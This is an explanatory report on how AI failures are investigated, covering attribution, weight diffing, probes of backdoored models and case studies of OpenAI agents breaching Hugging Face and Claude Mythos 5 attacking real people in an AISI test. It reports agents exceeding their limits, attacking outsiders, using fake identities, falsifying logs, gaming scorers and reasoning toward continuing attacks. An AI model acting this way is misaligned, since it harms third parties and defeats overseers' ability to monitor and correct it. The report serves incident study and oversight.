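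A difference in outputs doesn't always mean a different model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) points out that honest hosts also alter outputs through undocumented choices, such as default system prompts and limits on repetition. It may not matter to the shop which of these changed, since any of them could have caused the refunds. But the shop needs to have recorded a baseline before the incident, because tests begun on Monday can't establish which model answered on Saturday.

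### Tracing an answer to training data

With white-box access, an investigator can look for the training examples behind an answer, a task known as training-data attribution. Many methods use influence functions, which estimate how the answer would have changed if the developer had left out one example and trained the model again. A standard formula is

influence(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

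Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the answer under investigation. The gradient *g* gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on that text. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. If the gradients for *z* and *q* point the same way after correcting for this curvature, training on *z* should have made the answer more likely. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and computation as a key challenge for attribution.

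In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the approximations work. They trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical rule. Then they took the cases that only the full model got right and checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences responsible. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were the right kind. For facts, the best result was 35%, and for models trained on Wikipedia it was 26%. Many of the other sentences were related but didn't state the fact. For "Paris is the capital of France", a method might return sentences that mention only Paris.

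Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". They trained each model only once, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones, so their percentages may not apply to commercial models. But the study weakens the financial-adviser scenario, in which the provider's high confidence comes from attribution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say that investigators should treat attribution results as indicators rather than automatic proof.

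The choice of attribution method also affects the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Agreement between these types was low and varied with the task. A provider that wanted to blame a data supplier, or to clear itself, could therefore try several methods and report only the result that suited it. An investigator should ask which methods the provider tried and what each returned.

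A provider can check a suspicion by removing the suspect examples and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of changing the data. Retraining a large model from scratch for every suspicion would be far too expensive. Repeating a small fine-tuning run is much cheaper, so the poisoned fine-tuning set in the scenario is one of the easier cases to confirm.

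### Comparing weights

If a model behaved well before fine-tuning and badly afterwards, an investigator with both sets of weights can study the difference. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried this on models in which they had planted backdoors. Their method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, extracts the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best version put a token naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

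Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but an investigator would have to recognise it in the list. They also found ways to defeat every method they tested. An attacker can rearrange the model's internal units, which hides the backdoor from a comparison of weights. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs still reveals it, unless the attacker has also trained the model to behave normally on ordinary text. An accidental fault wouldn't be hidden in these ways, so the methods' failures matter mostly in cases of sabotage.

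The study's controls are relevant to accidents too. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One technique for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless model. It had detected text the model learned from its training prompts, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its new method identified the relevant change in all ten of its test models, while older methods missed it in four to six. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Two comparison methods correctly detected that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect, and neither method detected the assumption about gender.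 An investigator looking into the refunds could likewise find a real change in the model that was unrelated to them.

### Reading activations

The shop's logs don't show whether the model failed to detect the age of the coat order or detected it and approved the refund anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not answer the equivalent question about Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw from public advisories. The model's activations could help. An investigator with the weights and the exact input can recalculate them and apply a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify a particular piece of information in the activations.

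According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models, an accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model used it. A poor result doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too simple to find it. In the coat case, a successful probe would make it less likely that the model had failed to register the date, but it wouldn't show that the date played any part in the decision.

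The investigator can test whether the model used the date by removing it from the activations and letting the model continue. If the decision changes, the model was probably using the date, provided the edit removed nothing else. If the decision stays the same, the model may have ignored the date or stored it in a second place.

Probes are better suited to detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted backdoor. A simple probe almost perfectly separated inputs that set off the backdoor from those that did not, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. If a fault left as clear a trace, a provider could use a similar probe to look for other customers at risk before it understood the cause.

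### What fully open models allow

Anyone can have white-box access to a few models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the weights of its OLMo 2 models together with the training data, code, checkpoints and logs (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A shop that built its assistant on OLMo 2 could test successive checkpoints to find when the model began to approve late refunds, and then read the training data from that point.

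The institute also offers a search tool, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present in *OLMoTrace*. It looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool showed training documents containing the same words. If the refund assistant cited a made-up rule about returns, the shop could check whether the wording came from another retailer's website.

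Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The search can also miss a source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the search on computer code with renamed variables. It worked well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first. The search might not work on the refund decision itself, since a command to pay for a coat contains hardly any text to match.

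### When full access is not enough

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much access to internals helps an investigator. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had a second model write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this one, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

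The result may understate the value of internals for an incident investigation. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes failed to use the evidence from its tools, and it had no training records. It was also searching for an unknown behaviour, whereas the shop already knows that its assistant approves late refunds, and wants to find out why.

Finding the cause of a failure can be hard even for the company that trained the model. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of GPT-4o's excessive flattery was not obvious to OpenAI, which had trained the model and released the update. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. If the combination was to blame, there may be no single bad example for an attribution method to find, and undoing one change at a time might not reveal how the changes interact. To test every combination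 of three changes, a developer would have to train and compare eight versions of the model.

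## What can a company find out when it built and ran the model itself?

In July 2026, OpenAI had to investigate its own models after AI agents in one of its internal tests got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models and ran them on its own infrastructure, so it held all the records that a licence would have divided between two companies.

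Most of the activity in the incident came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale but ran without the safeguards that customers get. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that it should only be able to get by breaking into the target program.

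### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes more than 17,000 recorded events from an autonomous system of agents. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

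The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives its side of the next five days:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own internal systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the test within six hours. They saw no link to Hugging Face.
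- **20 July:** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned of its role by asking for help with credentials that the victim had already cancelled.

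OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, and the alert on 19 July concerned activity that was not part of it. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents attacking another company, but nobody was looking for those transcripts.

### The victim's half of the record

OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, their commands and the replies they received. Hugging Face had the records of what happened on its own servers, which it needed to work out the damage. On 21 July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies had described materially different attack paths. OpenAI had not said what data the agents had accessed.

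Hugging Face published a detailed timeline a week later, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July by matching its platform logs with agent logs it had recovered from a third party's machine, which the agents had used as a base. It found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. By then OpenAI had contributed to the post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported, so Hugging Face was no longer relying on its own evidence alone.

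Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its statement of 21 July. Outside reviewers later analysed the agents' reasoning and concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to the reviewers, the agents had found a way to generate the flags within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. A log of the agents' actions could hardly have shown which explanation was right, because an agent looking for solutions might well open the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer.

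OpenAI's own scoring code also showed that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents feared, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

### Commercial models and the attack logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face did not name the providers. After the two investigations met, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders broader access to its models for security work.

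The outside reviewers at OpenAI ran into the same kind of filter. OpenAI turned it off for them, which they called "crucial for our work". A model provider can therefore affect how quickly other companies investigate, even when it doesn't hold the logs.

### Findings that needed OpenAI's records

Several findings in the August report depend on records that Hugging Face did not have:

| Finding | Supporting records |
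|---|---|
| The research prototype did most of the work, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts of the test runs for each model |
| Agents in separate runs were leaving each other messages by 12 May | Timestamped files on an internal server, transcripts of training runs |
| Staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | An internal team's observations, monitoring alerts, responders' findings |
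| Training may have reinforced the behaviour | Reasoning, actions and outputs from training runs, and the rewards the agents received |
| Tasks that no model had ever solved drove much of the activity | Past test results for OpenAI's models, the agents' messages |
| Safeguards used in commercial products would have reduced or flagged the behaviour | New test runs, and saved transcripts that OpenAI passed through its safeguards |

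The finding about unsolved tasks combines records of earlier models' results with the agents' messages. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 might be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The messages alone would have shown that the agents were stuck, but not that every earlier model had failed on the same tasks.

For the finding about training, OpenAI searched the agents' reasoning, actions and outputs in past training runs for similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward, so training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also found that during one of the runs that produced the prototype, agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their task increasingly often. In one such run,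 the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the report, says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the prototype did in July. That caution is justified, because the records don't show that the prototype would have behaved well without the reinforcement. They show only that training rewarded similar behaviour and that the behaviour became more common. Training a comparable model without the rewarded episodes would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

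OpenAI had also adjusted its search, with hindsight, to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. This would turn up more cases than an ordinary review, but it would not by itself produce a rise in cases during training, as long as OpenAI applied the same search to the whole run.

### Warning signs that different teams saw

The evidence about warning signs is more direct. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

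On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal server, responders found signs that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server did not have the old messages, so some of the evidence from May and June might have been lost without the saved storage. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion.

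OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company had the relevant facts more than a month before the attack, but different teams held them. A shop and its model provider can fail to connect their evidence in much the same way, though OpenAI needed no contract or court order to combine its own.

### Testing the safeguards afterwards

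An integrated developer can also run new experiments. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the software and system prompt from its commercial products could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

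Both results call for caution, partly because they reflect well on products that OpenAI sells. OpenAI does not name the model behind the hundredfold figure, and it had stopped running the prototype by 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model. The estimate for the monitor is for the system OpenAI was using by late August, after it had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident.

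### What the outside reviewers received

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped OpenAI's lawyers with the investigation. OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks and how they affected others. OpenAI's report does not list the records CrowdStrike examined or separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from OpenAI's own, so readers can't tell which findings CrowdStrike checked.

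METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, as well as a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

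The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but very few held back, and the reviewers found none that tried to alert a human.

The first transcripts the reviewers received would not have supported such a full account. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the reviewers picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

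OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six only to a particular agent. They could measure how much the transcripts left out only because they also had the messages. An investigator who receives a selection of logs from a model provider could ask for a second, independent set of records to check what the selection leaves out.

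Even in the larger set, most transcripts seemed to lack a small amount of activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to estimate when each one took place. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified the record of a tool call. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but the two reports may refer to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so its own report does not address the difference.

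The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What they could not examine

OpenAI limited the review to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs from May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The reviewers had no mandate to judge the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The review also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so it provides no support for the finding that training may have reinforced that behaviour.

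According to The Decoder, METR had asked in an earlier post for investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to study their effect. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the training data. It could not run the prototype either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the reviewers could not replay a task to see how often the prototype would attack again.

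OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published review and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

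Journalists found other gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president avoided questions about the incident at a press event two days after the company's announcement, and that OpenAI then promised a technical report without giving a date. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the published report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. According to METR's report, which partly fills this gap, OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended weakness in the target program and warned them that other methods would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems.

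Some public authorities want to see more than the companies have published. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Did integration make the investigation easier?

OpenAI could get at the evidence much more easily because it had built the model and was running it itself. Within about a day of the alert, it had traced the activity to one test, stopped that test and found the credentials that led to Hugging Face. It could read the agents' full reasoning, which the deployer of a licensed model often can't, and compare the July transcripts with earlier training runs. If another company had been testing the same model under licence, it would have had to ask OpenAI for nearly all the evidence behind the finding about training.

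Because OpenAI both built and ran the model, its findings were harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI set the dates for the outside review, and the reviewers could examine only the records it gave them. It published its own full account five weeks after admitting responsibility. When one company provides the model and another deploys it, the deployer has its own logs and may have good reason to challenge the provider's account. Here only the victim was in a similar position. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no other company would have had thousands of logged events to compare with OpenAI's account.

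The internal test also left better evidence than many commercial products would. OpenAI still had detailed records from May when it began investigating in late July. If the agents had belonged to a customer using OpenAI's API with default settings, the abuse logs from May would have expired by then.

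## What happened when model provider and deployer investigated the same failure?

In the same month that OpenAI was investigating its own models, two organisations each held part of the evidence about a similar failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test when Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, began to act against real people unconnected to the test. AISI was the deployer because it had set up and was running the test, and Anthropic was the model provider. Both investigated, and both published their findings on 23 October 2026.

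The test used two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

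Nine in 43 is about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack unaided.

### What AISI could explain from its own records

AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI then had its configuration, the task instructions and the transcripts, as a well-prepared deployer would.

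The configuration explained part of the behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the task instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs with the faulty instructions.

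AISI could check how much that mistake mattered by looking at its other runs. In some of them, agents had the instructions they needed and still acted against outsiders, so the mistake was not the whole cause. AISI had to run the model again to learn more about its part in the failure.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access invented the tools' replies. This avoids the difficulty of replaying a task after the real websites have changed, but the model may detect that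 the replies are invented.

The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people, as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every experiment, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The misleading words may have encouraged the original attack, but the model continued it without them.

The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, a result compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three worrying. The other 22 suggest that an explicit ban, which the original test lacked, would have prevented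 many of the attacks.

The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the same situation in separate sessions. With about four of the added facts in the summary, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed some gap between their answers and their actions, though the wording of the question affected the result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all made by Anthropic.

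When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave reasons that did not support the answer. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers have such files too. Every faulty reason the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could therefore continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

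Another experiment tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated.

Here AISI had an advantage over either model provider because it could test both companies' models with the cyber filters off and read their full reasoning. This let it show that the problem was not confined to Anthropic. Most of the researchers' Mythos 5 runs in the new scenarios returned only summarised reasoning, so they used those runs to count attacks. To study the model's reasoning, they ran all 100 scenarios again with the full reasoning text.

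### The two reports side by side

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two organisations discussed their findings as they worked. The agreement between their findings is therefore weaker confirmation than if neither had known the other's results.

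XenoSpectrum summarises Anthropic's findings on the nine runs, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's verdict on the fake identities.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records held | Test configuration, task instructions, transcripts of all 122 runs, full reasoning; no training records | Complete transcripts under the agreement with AISI; training records and internals of its own models |
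| Experiments run | Replays with edited summaries, direct questions, 100 new scenarios on eight models | Close study of the most serious run, a review of the other eight, a comparison with newer models |
| Findings | Mythos 5 attacked most often, gave faulty reasons that favoured continuing, and attacked even when it acknowledged the harm in answer to a question | Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model compared. It repeatedly guessed the test computer's password in six of the other eight runs and tried to steer AI code reviewers in five. The fake identities were "a severe form of dishonesty" |
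| Questions left open | Whether newer models are better aligned or recognise that they are being tested; which part of training was responsible | How much better training contributed to the improvement in newer models |

Both teams had the same transcripts, and their reports agree about what Mythos 5 did. The reports differ on the causes, about which Anthropic had records that AISI lacked.

### Four incidents in a partner's test environments

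By October, Anthropic had already investigated four similar incidents, with the evidence divided differently. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic had the models and the transcripts, but an outside partner had built all the test environments. Anthropic was therefore both model provider and deployer, and the environment was the component it had obtained from another company.

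The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

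On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used AI agents for the search to save time, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had helped review the Hugging Face attack. The missed set contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January.

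The search had failed at its first step, deciding which transcripts to read. An accurate list of the test environments connected to the internet would have made that step much easier. Without one, whoever holds the transcripts has to look through the text for signs of a connection.

Anthropic did that in its next search, on a much larger scale. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests, training runs and logs from subagents, for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a filter that discarded 98% of the material. Anthropic does not mention commercial customers' traffic in its description of the 481 million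 transcripts, so the result may be weak evidence about what had happened in those customers' systems.

AISI also searched its own past tests, scanning around 40,000 transcripts with close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI and Anthropic could both look back over months because they had kept the records, and Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened.

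### A verdict that changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. That explanation attributed most of the fault to the environment. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

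Several experiments had changed its view of the PyPI incident. Researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, then resumed the run from selected points. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

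Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations, which only the model provider could do. The activations "weakly" suggested that the model was sometimes less confident internally than its statements implied. So the strongest evidence came from transcripts and re-runs, much as it did at AISI. A deployer with complete transcripts, full reasoning and continued use of the same model could have answered most of this question without the activations.

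The other incidents had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped once it realised that it was on the real internet, but in re-runs it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. An investigator who had seen only the original transcript would probably have judged that model too favourably.

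### Why did newer models behave better?

XenoSpectrum presents the October reports as disagreeing on this point. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training, which teaches models to act as intended and respect limits, may have contributed. AISI replied, in effect, that the newer models might have recognised the test and behaved cautiously.

The primary texts disagree less than this suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently separate the effect of training from that of awareness of being tested, which had increased at the same time. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. In its September report, Anthropic cautiously offered better training as a hypothesis. In its simulation of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after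 correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured cybersecurity task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's new scenarios, the same two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. But when AISI resumed the original attack part-way through, with the attack already in the model's summary, both frequently continued it.

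Anthropic's and AISI's positions differ partly because only Anthropic could experiment with training. It added alignment exercises to a training run and found that biased reasoning decreased on a test it had kept out of training. This result supports the training explanation but doesn't fully answer AISI's doubt, since a model might recognise the new test as well.

A more direct experiment would reduce a model's awareness of being tested and check whether it attacked more often. Anthropic is better placed to try this because it can detect the awareness in a model's internals even when the model does not mention it. It reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic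 gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If cheema is right, the question remains open both because AISI lacked access and because of which experiments Anthropic chose to report.

### What the training records added

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task. They describe their evidence as indirect and recommend that researchers with detailed information about the training investigate further.

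For the September report, Anthropic looked at its training transcripts and found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. It inferred that its training tasks did not directly encourage the behaviour, and it found no single root cause. By contrast, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that some of the behaviour it was looking for did become more common during training.

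A flat rate is evidence against the simplest version of AISI's suspicion, that each round of training makes the habit stronger. But the model might have acquired the habit at an earlier stage, or training might have rewarded it just often enough to keep it from disappearing. AISI could not check any of this itself. Its report cites Anthropic's analysis but still lists the lack of training information as a limitation.

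METR may be able to check more, because its agreement with Anthropic on the four partner incidents gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two could extend it. AISI also committed to sharing the transcripts from its own incident with METR. METR had much narrower access for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

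### How far do these tests resemble an ordinary licence?

At least in AISI's case, the evidence was divided much as it is when a licensed AI component fails. AISI was on the deployer's side, like a shop that uses a licensed refund assistant.

In most other respects AISI was much better off than the shop would be. Anthropic let it switch off safety filters and read the model's full reasoning, while ordinary customers get at most a summary. AISI kept transcripts of every run and could design experiments and run them hundreds of times. Anthropic's researchers worked with its staff for weeks, and the model that failed was still available for re-runs. According to iTnews, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work.

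Even this access depended on Anthropic's consent. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. AISI included the model in its October experiments, so the exclusion either ended or did not cover this investigation.

The method of changing one piece of evidence at a time and re-running the model carries over to commercial products, provided that the customer has saved the full text and can still use the same version. The attack rates do not carry over, because all these models were attempting difficult hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, and a refund assistant has no reason to look for a way into a stranger's software project.

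### Two commercial failures

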